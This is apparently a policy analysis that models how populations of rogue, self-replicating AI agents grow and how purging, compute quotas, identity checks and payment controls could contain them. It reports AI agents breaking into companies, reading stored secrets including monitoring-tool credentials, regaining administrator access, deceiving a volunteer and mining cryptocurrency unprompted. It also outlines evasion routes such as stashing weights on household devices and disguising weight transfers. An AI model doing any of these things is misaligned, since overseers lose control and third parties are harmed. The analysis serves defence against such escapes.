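OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days after the June alert, so detection was not the slowest part of its response. Responders correctly traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but failed to recognise how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents later read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Agents with such credentials might also be able to slow later detection.

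Hugging Face acted faster. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates the company's decision to cut off the agents to 13 July. The last action in the company's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), came at 14:14 UTC that day, about 46 hours after the first command on its machines. The attack had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its improvements an alarm that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

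But Hugging Face could only evict the agents, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. Three days later, it still did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know that they had attacked anyone. Six days passed between the last action at Hugging Face and OpenAI's first move to stop the tests. Once OpenAI took an alert seriously, it needed only five and a half hours. In a purge across thousands of stolen machines, the people who notice a copy would rarely be able to switch it off, so delays like this could be normal.

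The agents also came back, first using the rebuilt server to reach the internet again about 47 hours after it went online. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have prevented this, so responders also had to find and cancel everything those agents had stolen.

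Defenders can use AI to speed up identification. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the attackers' actions failed, which helps explain why sorting through them by hand would take so long. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack data, so the company had to run an open-weight model on its own machines instead. A purging team that has not prepared for such refusals will lose time during an outbreak.

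The fall in the agents' activity is a poor basis for estimating r, because many runs ended without anyone removing them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Activity peaked on 11 July and had dropped sharply by the end of the 13th. Many runs, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified, had ended by the morning of the 12th, a day before Hugging Face cut off access and a week before OpenAI responded.

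### Why a late start is so expensive

The response delay, L, occurs once per outbreak, whereas the removal time, 1/r, applies to each copy. A team might take a month to notice an outbreak and then, knowing what to look for, remove each copy within hours. Another team might start on the first day but need three weeks to remove each copy. OpenAI began stopping the agents between 11 and 12 days after they returned to the internet.

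The illustrative figures below show how much a population grows during a delay if it loses no copies. The last column shows how short purging must then make a copy's average life just to stop further growth.

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 days | Growth in 14 days | Average life that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000-fold | 16,000-fold | 1.4 days |
| 3 days | 10-fold | 25-fold | 4.3 days |
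| 7 days | 2.7-fold | 4-fold | 10 days |

Suppose one copy starts a lineage that doubles every three days. Purging begins on day ten, and from then on the removal rate exceeds the replication rate by 0.10 per day (r − b = 0.10). The copies run for about 140 copy-days in total before they die out. Doubling the margin to 0.20 cuts this to 90, but keeping the margin at 0.10 and starting on day five cuts it to 41. Starting early helps even more when replication is faster.

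*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) reached a similar conclusion about speed by simulating defences against Code-Red, a computer worm that infected about 359,000 machines in under fourteen hours in 2001. A defence that blocked the network address of each infected machine had to react within tens of minutes, while one that filtered out traffic containing the worm's code could take a couple of hours.

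Address blocking was more demanding than filtering because defenders had to detect each newly infected machine separately, so their reaction time corresponded to 1/r. With filtering, defenders had to recognise the worm only once, and every participating network could then block it, so their reaction time corresponded to L. A purge of rogue copies would benefit greatly from a similar signature, such as a reliable way for every cloud provider to recognise the same model and its software. But copies of an AI agent can vary their behaviour much more than Code-Red could, and nobody has shown that such a signature would keep working.

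### When the pool fills first

The next table shows how many copies a purge would face if a lineage started with one copy and its growth slowed as it filled the reachable pool, K. (These are illustrative figures from the standard logistic equation, with no removal during the delay.)

| Delay before purging | Doubling time | Copies if K is 10,000 | Copies if K is 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | 930 | 1,000 |
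| 10 days | 3 days | 10 | 10 |
| 60 days | 1 day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 60 days | 3 days | 9,900 | 91,000 |

After ten days, the doubling time makes a hundredfold difference to the number of copies responders must remove, and the size of the pool hardly matters. After sixty days, the number depends almost entirely on the size of the pool. A better measurement of replication time would then help little in planning the removal, while a limit that cut the pool by nine-tenths would cut the responders' work by about nine-tenths.

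Replication time becomes important again once the purge begins, because every removal frees a machine that another copy can take.

The calculations so far assume that defenders remove the same fraction of copies each day, however many there are. A team of investigators is more likely to have a maximum number it can remove per day. If that number is 50 and the population doubles every three days (b = 0.23), the team can keep up with at most 50/0.23, or about 216 copies. One copy becomes 216 in 23 days. If the population doubles daily, the limit is 72 copies, reached in six days. A team that starts later than this falls further behind until the pool fills up or the team gets more capacity.

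Automation can greatly raise the maximum removal rate when one organisation controls all the machines. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. No authority could do the same on machines belonging to thousands of different owners.

### Copies that no one can reach

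Some copies escape removal because of where they run, and a high average removal rate can hide them just as it can hide a more evasive strain. Suppose defenders remove 900 of 1,000 copies at a rate of 0.5 per day, but the other 100 are on machines they cannot find or have no power over. The average removal rate is 0.45 per day, well above b = 0.10, yet the unreachable copies still grow at a rate of 0.10 per day while the reachable ones decline at 0.40.

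In the first week, the purge reduces the total from 1,000 copies to about 256, but most of the remaining copies are already unreachable. By day 23 the population is back at 1,000, with almost all of them unreachable. An official who judged the purge on its first week might well have thought it was succeeding and cut its budget.

This assumes that the offspring of unreachable copies are unreachable too, which is plausible if the copies spread within one badly run network or a country that refuses to cooperate. If each new copy instead lands at random, with a 90% chance of being on a reachable machine, the long-run growth rate falls from 0.10 to 0.012 per day, and the population doubles every 57 days instead of every seven. Losing another 2% of all copies a day to broken machines or expired passwords would then make the population shrink. If the offspring of unreachable copies were also unreachable,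 the same loss would only slow growth to 0.08 per day. Knowing where new copies end up can therefore matter more than knowing the average removal rate precisely.

Botnets, the networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely, provide some evidence that removal can take years when defenders cannot reach the machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured the clean-up of the Conficker botnet in 62 countries. Six years after defenders had cut its operators off, nearly a million machines were still infected. National anti-botnet centres had no visible effect, and the clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers. Conficker had become harmless enough that some internet providers may not have bothered to remove it, so an active threat would probably get more attention.

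Defenders have done better when a botnet depended on a few control servers. In October 2020, Microsoft and its partners disabled 62 of the 69 TrickBot servers they had initially identified, then 58 of the 59 that the operators added. TrickBot still survived, and in November 2021 it helped rebuild Emotet, another botnet, which police in several countries had taken down ten months earlier.

A rogue population might have no control servers. The copies in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* ran their models locally and needed nothing from outside once installed. The paper concludes that defenders would have to disable every copy. Rogue copies would also not need criminals to rebuild the network.

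Copies spread across household devices would be hard to find but fragile. The slow replicator that Zhou and Freeman tested needed fifteen television boxes to run one copy. If each box has a 1% chance per day of being unplugged or reset, a copy that needs all fifteen has a 14% chance per day of stopping. To keep running, it would have to keep finding replacement boxes, in addition to any it needed for new copies.

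### Proposals for eradication on a large scale

If investigators cannot remove copies one at a time, a government could shut down the infrastructure they all depend on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops a rogue AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which eliminates it. Containment might mean closing particular data centres, cutting off parts of a network or, in the worst case, shutting down electricity supplies. The rogue AI may survive containment in a limited form, so it could operate freely again if the government restores the networks before eliminating it.

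A hidden copy could prepare for this. In one of Gruetzemacher's hypothetical examples, an AI saves pieces of its weights on many consumer devices, along with an ordinary program that monitors the news. When the program detects that restrictions are easing, it reassembles the model and restarts it. Until then, the stored weights would not count as a rogue copy, so the outbreak could resume months after N reached zero.

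Vermeer's proposed "hunter/killer" AI would search for rogue copies and destroy them, which would raise r. Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably need to be as unconstrained as the AI it hunts, and such a program could itself become a new source of rogue copies. Vermeer has also suggested "digital vermin", harmless programs that multiply quickly and compete with rogue AI for computing resources. In the growth equation they would shrink the reachable pool and perhaps raise r, though they would presumably hinder honest users too. Vermeer doubts that they could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher would reserve both tools for neutralisation because they cannot immediately cut a rogue AI off from the infrastructure it needs.

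Vermeer writes that shutting down the global internet completely would be particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher replies that partial disruption could still help, but concedes that copies would probably keep spreading. The surest method would be to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he thinks this is unlikely to happen unless the damage is close to existential.

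The larger difficulty is that drastic measures are likely to come late. Gruetzemacher argues that a government should use each level of containment only when the incident's harm is comparable to the harm the containment would do. This is sensible for any single decision, but when the population of agents is growing, it means the government waits until there are many copies. The delay L is therefore long for the measures meant to work when ordinary purging has failed.

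He also proposes automatic circuit-breakers, which disconnect systems with almost no delay when activity crosses a preset limit. But he recommends them mainly for accidents such as runaway interactions between AI systems. Against an AI that deliberately resists control, he prefers step-by-step escalation, with officials approving each step. This makes a false alarm less likely to shut down a hospital's power, but a population that doubles every day or two doubles several more times while officials decide.

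## Cost per copy, and what compute and payment limits can change

A rogue copy on a rented server stops when it can no longer pay the bill, even if nobody has found it. Limiting rogue copies' access to money is therefore attractive, provided that they need to pay.

### Growth on a budget

A copy that rents its compute earns e dollars a day and pays a running cost of k. Starting another copy costs s, which covers the deposit on a second server, an account to rent it under and a few days' rent before the new copy earns anything. If a copy spends its whole surplus on expansion, it can afford at most

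(e − k)/s

new copies a day. It also needs the skill to start them. The actual replication rate b is therefore the smaller of this figure and the technical rate, κq/τ.

Suppose a copy earns $60 a day, pays $36 a day in rent and needs $240 to start another copy. (These figures, like those in the other worked examples here, are illustrative.) Its daily surplus of $24 covers a tenth of the cost of a new copy, so b is 0.10 per day. If payment controls take away 20% of its income, the surplus falls to $12 and the growth rate halves. If they take away 40%, the copy can only cover its rent, and growth stops.

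Small losses do this much damage because the copy's margin is thin. A copy that earned $360 a day and paid the same rent would stop growing only after losing 90% of its income. How well payment controls work therefore depends heavily on how profitable rogue copies are.

Payment controls can also succeed without stopping all purchases. At a surplus of $24 a day, a copy needs ten days to save enough to buy its next copy, and the population shrinks if the average copy lasts less than that. If purging has already cut the average life to twelve days, controls only have to lengthen the saving time from ten days to twelve, which requires a 7% cut in income.

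All this assumes that money limits the copies' growth. Suppose each copy can afford to start 0.10 new copies a day but has the technical ability to start only 0.04. Payment controls then don't slow growth until they have cut income by more than 24%, to below $45.60 a day. Until controls arrive, each copy also saves the $14.40 a day that it cannot usefully spend on expansion. After 100 days it has $1,440, enough to pay its rent for 40 days with no income, so controls that arrive late may take weeks to have any effect.

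For copies that rent servers, money will probably be a tighter limit than the technical rate. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B took roughly an hour per attempt, including breaking into the target, and succeeded a third of the time. That is about eight new copies a day. An agent that rents a server doesn't need to break in, so its technical rate would be as low as 0.04 copies a day only if another obstacle slowed it, for example if it applied for one account a day and 96% of its applications failed an identity check.

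### What a copy costs to run

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* gives cloud prices as of May 2026 for the hardware in its tests. Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older data-centre GPU that rents for $1–2 an hour. The larger Qwen3.5-122B needed two of the newer H100s, which together rent for $5–8 an hour. The last column below keeps income at $60 a day and the cost of a new copy at $240.

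| Hardware | Price per hour | Running cost per day | New copies each copy can afford per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100, cheapest | $1.00 | $24 | 0.15 |
| One A100, middle of the range | $1.50 | $36 | 0.10 |
| One A100, dearest | $2.00 | $48 | 0.05 |
| Two H100s, cheapest | $5.00 | $120 | None (loses $60 a day) |
| Two H100s, dearest | $8.00 | $192 | None (loses $132 a day) |

A twofold difference in the price of an A100 changes growth threefold. The same copy would not earn enough to cover the rent on two H100s. The larger model would need to earn at least $120 a day to keep running, and it replicated less reliably than the smaller one in Palisade's tests, so a rogue population that paid rent would probably consist of small models.

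The price of a GPU can overstate k, because one server can run several agents at once. If four copies share an A100 at $36 a day, each costs only $9 a day, but they would work more slowly, and a single cancelled account would stop all four. Rohlf (2024) points out in *AI Replication* that an agent would always know exactly when its resources will run out, and could delay that date by accepting lower precision and accuracy. A copy short of money might therefore get worse at its work for a while before it shuts down.

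If each of the 13,000 replicas in Palisade's simulation needed two H100s, renting the hardware would cost $65,000 to $104,000 an hour. Few criminals could pay that for long, so a population of this size and type would almost have to run on stolen machines.

### What agents can earn by themselves

The $60 a day income figure is the least well supported number in the example, because claims about what agents can earn unaided rest mostly on argument.

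Rohlf lists legal ways for an agent to make money more or less anonymously, including freelance writing, programming, surveys, affiliate marketing and bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reports of security flaws). Few of these pay enough for a person to live on, but an agent can work around the clock. He expects such work to cover the compute for replication but not for training new models. At one cent per task, an agent would need to complete 3,600 tasks a day, or one every 24 seconds, to pay $36 a day for an A100. One $20,000 bug bounty would pay for an A100 for about a year and a half.

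Competition from honest businesses is a good reason to expect less than this. If a small open-weight model can do a job, those businesses can use the same model or a better one. They can also buy compute in bulk, sign contracts and build a reputation, none of which is easy for an agent in hiding. Competition would then push the price of the work down towards the honest firms' costs, and a rogue copy would be unlikely to make any surplus. It therefore seems that modest payment controls could wipe out the income from lawful work.

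Crime might pay far better. Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, though a few very large payments may well dominate that average. At $240 for set-up and $36 a day for rent, $5 million would start about 3,800 copies and run each of them for a month. Losing a fifth of the money would hardly matter, because the remaining $4 million would still start and run about 3,000 copies for the same time. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* summarises METR's view that rogue agents could earn significant revenue by moving into existing scam markets. That view is about what agents might be able to do, and doesn't record a case of an agent doing it.

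In the closest thing to a real case, ROME, an AI agent from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, began mining cryptocurrency in early 2026. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) quotes the researchers as reporting that no prompt included instructions to mine, and that the security alerts came from their own training servers. Qubit's *Sikerült megfigyelni, ahogy az AI biztonsági réseket kihasználva másolja le* (2026), relaying the Guardian, instead reports that the agent broke out to mine on external servers. The first version seems more likely because the researchers were closer to the event.

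In either version, the agent was using compute it did not pay for. Mining on rented GPUs should normally lose money, since otherwise the owners would mine with them instead of renting them out. ROME is therefore evidence that an agent may seek resources without being told to, but it provides almost no evidence on whether an agent could earn enough to rent its own compute.

### When the compute is stolen

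If a copy runs on a stolen machine, k and s are both close to zero. The surplus then pays for any number of new copies, so money no longer limits growth and b returns to the technical rate, κq/τ.

Guan and colleagues' experimental worm worked this way, running its open-weight model on the machines it had broken into. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, calls it a "persistent, self-sufficient virus". It was self-sufficient financially, because freezing a bank account would not have stopped any copy. But it still had to find machines with enough spare computing power, which the researchers' network supplied.

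An agent that steals compute doesn't pay for it, but it risks being noticed. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist whom Qubit quotes, argues that a company's IT department would easily spot the traffic from moving a model of over 100 gigabytes across its network. The files that Palisade's agents moved for the larger Qwen model totaled about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to transfer on a one-gigabit connection and more than two and a half hours on a 100-megabit one.

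O'Reilly is probably right about an ordinary office. His argument is weaker for companies that work with AI, because their staff move files of this size all the time, and those companies own many of the machines a rogue copy would target. In a few of Palisade's runs, the agent also decided by itself to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. This would look to a network monitor much like an employee trying out a new model.

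Once rent no longer limits the population, the reachable pool K does. The Palisade paper predicts that the small share of internet-facing servers with suitable GPUs will grow as models shrink and more companies install GPUs. Suppose an agent can reach a million servers, 2% have a suitable GPU, and 5% of those have a flaw the agent can exploit, which gives a pool of 1,000 machines. A smaller model that could run on 10% of the servers would raise the pool to 5,000, while patching half of the flaws would halve either figure.

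There is a precedent for shrinking the pool. Rohlf notes that early internet worms could infect a double-digit percentage of all hosts within hours, but such outbreaks became rarer after the 2000s. The causes he gives include quicker patching, software that is harder to exploit, a greater variety of systems and organised efforts to neutralise worms as they spread. He was also optimistic because, in October 2024, he judged that no existing model had the hacking skills to replicate. In 2026 several models did replicate by hacking, though only against easy targets.

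Household devices like those that Zhou and Freeman tested could add to the pool too.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 of a much larger threat, predicting that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*). Botnets run on hijacked computers rather than rented ones, so if Amodei is right, payment controls would be almost useless against the outcome that worries him most. This is a forecast, and Amodei was arguing for slower AI development when he made it.

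### Stolen accounts and borrowed clusters

An agent can also use a stolen account to run on legitimately rented compute, and the victim gets the bill. Identity checks do not help because the victim has already passed them.

Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes such an attempt. A human attacker set an AI agent to search the AI company Perplexity for cloud credentials that would give access to Amazon Bedrock, which offers AI models from several developers. The agent probed Perplexity for two weeks and got nothing.

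At a second company, the agent found a working access token that someone had deleted from the code but left in its history. It used the token to take over a customer's workspace and obtain temporary Amazon credentials, but these did not allow it to use Bedrock. At a third company, it installed a program that ran commands for the attacker over 15 hours and collected stored passwords.

A person started and ran this campaign, and the agent did not try to copy itself, but the case still shows which defences matter when the thief does not intend to pay. The second company's credentials were useless for running models because they had narrow permissions. Where permissions are broader, a spending cap on each account and an alarm for jumps in GPU use would presumably limit the damage.

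An agent that uses a model through a service like Bedrock is easier to stop than one with its own weights, because the provider can block the account and cut off model access for all the agents that share that account at once.

AI developers' own computers may be the most convenient target. The Albanian news site Albeu, relaying a TechCrunch report, cites Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Gray thinks unauthorised replication may be more likely in an environment already built to run powerful models. An agent there needs no payment card or customer account, and the GPUs and software are ready to use.

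The computer scientist Stuart Russell believes that something close to this has already happened. In Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, he says that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI has confirmed a server takeover and administrator accounts, which are serious but do not establish how much computing power the agents controlled. Either way, only OpenAI could have usefully limited them, as no cloud provider or bank could have refused them anything.

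### The share of copies that pay rent

Payment limits can only prevent the copies that would have paid. Call the share of new copies that start on rented compute ρ (rho). If limits stop all of these and nothing else changes, the replication rate falls from b to b(1 − ρ), and the population shrinks if

ρ > 1 − r/b

With b = 0.10 and r = 0.08, payment limits turn growth into decline if more than 20% of new copies are on rented compute. With r = 0.05, that share must be more than 50%. If the true share is 10%, a government that spent its whole budget on payment limits would only slow growth somewhat in both cases, even if the limits worked perfectly.

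That calculation overstates the effect of payment limits if copies that cannot rent compute steal it instead. Suppose 60% of new copies would have run on rented compute, and half of those blocked from renting manage to steal it. The limits then reduce b by only 30%, from 0.10 to 0.07. That is enough to bring b below r if r is 0.08, but not if r is 0.05.

Conversely, stolen machines can fund rented ones. A copy that earns $60 a day on a stolen machine has no running costs, so it can spend all of that on rented copies. At $240 each, it could buy 0.25 new copies a day, two and a half times as many as a copy that earns the same but pays $36 a day in rent. Identity checks on new rentals would block this growth, even though it starts on stolen machines.

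An investigator who estimates ρ by counting the copies already running could get it badly wrong, because what matters is where new copies can start once renting is difficult. Suppose that 90 of 100 known copies pay rent, and that the other ten run on stolen machines and produce new copies only on stolen machines. Payment limits could eliminate the 90. But if the other ten have b = 0.10 and r = 0.05, there will be 100 copies again after about 46 days, and none of them will pay rent.

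This makes ρ as important as b or r for choosing between purging and preemptive limits, but ρ has been studied much less. Palisade and the builders of the worm tested only stolen compute. An experiment could give an agent a small budget as well as vulnerable machines, then tighten the payment rules. This would show both the initial share and how many copies switch.

### Identity checks and account quotas

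In late 2026, cloud providers usually require a means of payment to rent a server but only sometimes require proof of identity, according to Albeu.

RepliBench, from April 2025, is the best-known test of whether agents can get past such limits. Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* reports that the models in the original evaluation could start cloud resources but struggled with customer identity checks and with keeping installations stable.

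That result is now old. Palisade's results show that newer models are clearly better at installing copies, but its agents broke into their servers and so never had to prove who they were. We can't assume that agents still fail identity checks, or that they have improved at them as fast as they have at copying. Playtech adds that people can supply resources that an agent cannot get by itself. With one accomplice who has a passport, an agent might not need to be able to pass identity checks itself.

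For this reason, an identity check is probably better treated as an added cost than as an absolute barrier. Let A be the cost of getting one verified account, whether by forging documents, buying someone else's account or paying an accomplice. Let Q be the number of copies the account can run before it reaches its quota, the provider's limit on how much compute one customer may use. Each new copy then costs s + A/Q.

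| Cost of a verified account (A) | Copies per account (Q) | Cost of a new copy | New copies each copy can afford per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | $240 | 0.10 |
| $500 | 50 | $250 | 0.096 |
| $500 | 1 | $740 | 0.032 |

Identity checks and quotas achieve very little separately, but together they cut growth by two-thirds. A strict identity check adds only $10 to the cost of each copy if one account can run fifty copies, and a strict quota adds no cost if accounts are free. Using both would also slow an agent that had just collected a ransom, because it would still need a verified account for every copy.

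Help Net Security reports that the attacker in the Perplexity case rotated through more than 40 disposable email accounts and about 290 proxy addresses (which hide where traffic comes from) to avoid being blocked. Verified cloud accounts are much harder to get than email accounts, but when a provider offers free accounts and checks only an email address, an attacker can get around its per-account limits by opening more accounts.

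Large cloud providers commonly give new customers a low GPU quota and raise it on request, so they already have a way to combine the two controls. These controls don't cover permissionless GPU markets, where hardware owners rent to anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet and no central company checks the customer. Strict rules at the large providers would push rogue copies towards these markets.

The rules could still be worth having. If unchecked GPUs cost $48 a day instead of $36, growth in the example halves. If only 2,000 suitable unchecked GPUs are available to rent, the rented population cannot grow much beyond 2,000 copies unless copies share GPUs. But if unchecked GPUs are cheap and plentiful, the rules would do little to limit the copies and would mostly inconvenience everyone else.

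### Payment screening and frozen money

When a bank or cryptocurrency exchange blocks a share of a copy's earnings, e falls directly. Blocking the copy's payments to its cloud provider has the same effect if the copy has no other way to pay.

Rohlf thinks an agent would find it hard to open an ordinary bank account without stealing an identity, but that cryptocurrencies and some online payment services may let it store and spend money. Stablecoins are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze the coins held at a particular address, whereas Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this.

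A freeze requires someone to have linked the address to a rogue copy, so it is part of purging, although the power to freeze has to be in place beforehand. If fifty copies pay for compute from one wallet, a single freeze can stop them all when their prepaid time runs out, including copies that investigators never found. To guard against this, a sensible agent would spread its savings over many wallets or pay for several months of compute in advance.

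Very large thefts can succeed despite payment screening. Rohlf cites estimates that North Korea stole between $600 million and $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022. Unlike North Korea's thieves, a rogue copy would not have a state behind it or people to move the money, so these estimates are closer to an upper bound than a forecast of what it could steal.

### What honest customers pay

Compute and payment limits mostly affect people who have done nothing wrong, because there are so many more of them than rogue copies. Suppose cloud providers open a million accounts a year and rogue copies apply for 100 of them. A check that catches 90% of the rogue applications and wrongly rejects 1% of the honest ones would turn away about 10,000 honest customers to stop 90 copies.

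Most of this burden is avoidable. If only 50,000 of the million customers want a GPU that could run a capable model, providers can check just those customers. At the same error rates, the check would wrongly stop about 500 honest customers instead of 10,000, and would still stop 90 copies. A copy that rents an ordinary server and sends its questions to a model on a stolen account would avoid this check, so providers also need tight permissions and spending caps.

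Identity checks would also be more likely to wrongly reject students, small firms and people without standard documents or a credit card than large companies, and those rejected would be more likely to give up. Some researchers and dissidents have good reasons to rent compute anonymously. Permissionless markets serve both these people and rogue copies.

Providers also cannot solve the problem by refusing every customer that behaves like a program, because people increasingly give AI agents a budget and permission to buy things. An agent that opens an account and rents a GPU may be doing what its owner asked. The provider has to check whether a person is accountable for the agent, which takes longer and is more intrusive than checking whether the customer is human.

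If only one rogue copy a year tried to rent a GPU, the narrower check would have a 90% chance of stopping it but would still turn away 500 honest customers.

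## Creation rate: how often new rogue lineages start

How often new lineages start partly determines how many rogue copies there are to stop, and whether it is worth turning away 500 honest customers to stop one depends on that number.

The creation rate, c, is the number of new lineages that start each day from outside the rogue population. When agents start lineages by accident or on their own, c is the number of agent runs per day multiplied by the probability that a run leaves behind an unauthorised agent that can help start others. A run is one session in which an agent works on a task. With a million runs a day and a probability of one in 30 million per run, c = 1/30, or about one new lineage a month. For deliberate release, c is the number of people able to release an agent multiplied by the probability that each of them does so on a given day.

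### Starts and copies

The creation rate, c, covers only the start of new lineages, although people often also use "creation" for rogue agents copying themselves. An agent that escapes its developer's servers and keeps running elsewhere adds to c. If it then installs a copy on a second machine, that copy counts towards the replication rate, b. A program that restarts a model from stored weights after a purge adds to c again.

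Confusing creation with replication can leave defenders badly prepared. Suppose investigators remove 20% of copies a day, see two new copies appear each day, and find that the population stays at ten. One new copy a day might come from outside and the other from replication by the existing ten (c = 1, b = 0.10), or both might come from outside with no replication at all (c = 2, b = 0). If a budget cut then halves the removal rate to 10%, the population in the second case rises to 20 and stops. In the first case, replication now matches removal, which is the growth threshold, so the population gains one copy a day indefinitely. Investigators can tell the two cases apart only by tracing where each copy came from.

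### What a change in c does

Below the growth threshold, the settled population is c/(r − b), so halving c halves it.

Above the threshold, a lineage that starts from one copy escapes chance extinction with probability 1 − r/b, so lasting lineages appear at a rate of c(1 − r/b). With one start a month, b = 0.25 and r = 0.20, one lineage in five lasts, and a lasting one appears about every five months. Halving c doubles the wait to ten months. So does raising r by only an eighth, to 0.225. Raising r to 0.25 removes the possibility in this model, because every lineage then dies out eventually. (A defender would still want a margin. Exactly at the threshold, a few lineages survive for so long that the average running time is infinite.)

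Halving c doubles the average wait for a lasting lineage, but one is still likely within a year. If new lineages start at random times, the chance falls from 91% to 70%. A tenfold cut in c leaves a 21% chance.

These figures assume, unrealistically, that defenders remove copies at full speed from the first day. Lineages that die out by chance mostly do so while they are small and nobody has noticed them yet. Suppose only 5% of copies fail each day for the first ten days, and purging then raises r to 0.20. About 57% of lineages would last instead of 20%, and a lasting one would appear every 53 days, so the ten-day delay does almost as much harm as tripling c.

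### When authorised agents keep producing rogue ones

So far we have assumed that c is constant, but companies run more agents every year. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, works out what happens to a rogue population whose source is growing.

Cadotte's example is a coding agent that may copy itself to split up a large task. A small fraction of the copies start making others outside the authorised environment, and monitoring removes these unauthorised copies fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average. Every unauthorised lineage therefore dies out. Yet the expected number of unauthorised copies can still grow without limit, because the expanding authorised population keeps starting new lineages. Cadotte calls this a source–sink model, in which one population supplies members to another that would otherwise shrink.

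Let H be the number of authorised agents and U the number of unauthorised ones. (Cadotte uses b and c for other quantities, so some letters here differ from his.) From one generation to the next,

H(next) = aH

U(next) = wU + vH

Here a is the factor by which the authorised population grows, w is the average number of successors an unauthorised copy leaves, and v is the average number of unauthorised copies each authorised agent produces. If a is above 1 and w is below 1, the unauthorised population U eventually grows by the factor a too, and the ratio of unauthorised to authorised agents settles at v/(a − w).

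Suppose there are 100,000 authorised agents, their number grows by 10% a generation, and one in 10,000 produces an unauthorised copy each generation. If w = 0.8, an unauthorised lineage averages five copies in total before it dies out. Even so, the number of unauthorised copies rises from zero to 83 after ten generations and about 3,900 after fifty, when there is one for every 3,000 authorised agents.

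The mathematics is sound and fairly standard, and Cadotte credits earlier research on branching processes for much of it. The result depends on v staying constant while the authorised population grows, but he doesn't measure v. If developers cut v as fast as they add agents, the supply of new lineages stays steady and the unauthorised population levels off.

Defenders who rely on purging therefore have more and more copies to remove. In the earlier example, c = 1, b = 0.10, r = 0.20 and the population settles at ten. If agent use doubles every year and the chance that a run starts a rogue lineage stays the same, c reaches 32 after five years, and the population grows to about 320 if r has not changed. To hold it at ten, defenders would need to raise r to 3.3 per day. That would cut a copy's average life from five days to about seven hours and require 33 removals a day instead of two.

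Halving the chance per run every year would also keep the population at ten, with no extra purging. This is a job for the companies running the agents, which can restrict who may copy a model and what a new copy may reach. A government that compares only purging with limits on compute and payments could miss this option, which may be the cheapest. Between those two, a rising c favours limits, because purging costs more with every copy, whereas a limit that halves a population of ten would also halve one of 320, with roughly the same burden on honest customers.

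Cadotte also gives an upper limit on the expected burden from escapes, which is a baseline plus the product of the number of opportunities to reproduce, the highest escape chance and the most that one escape can add. With no baseline, a million opportunities, an escape chance of one in 100,000 and five copies per escape, the limit is 50 copies. Because this limits only the average, the chance of ending up with 500 or more could still be as high as 10%. The limit also requires a cap on what one escape can add, and when b is greater than r, only the reachable pool and the time available provide that cap.

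### What the incidents of 2026 offer as a base rate

After agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, other developers went back through their own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems, affecting three organisations in total. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left access open.

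In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real machines. The machines ran an ordinary program with no AI model in it, so the incident adds nothing to c. It provides a little evidence about payment and identity checks. The model needed a phone number to open an email account, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, but failed. It then found an email provider that didn't require a phone number.

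The UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned behaviour far more often. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

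Meta's Muse Spark also broke into one company, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 and stopped each time it detected that the company was real.

| Runs examined | What happened | Frequency | Rogue lineages reported |
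|---|---|---|---|
| 141,006 at Anthropic | Break-ins in 6 runs, at 3 organisations | 1 run in 23,500 | None |
| 122 at AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs | 1 run in 12 | None |
| Not reported, Meta | Break-in at 1 company | Unknown | None |
| Not reported, Google | Break-ins at 3 companies | Unknown | None |

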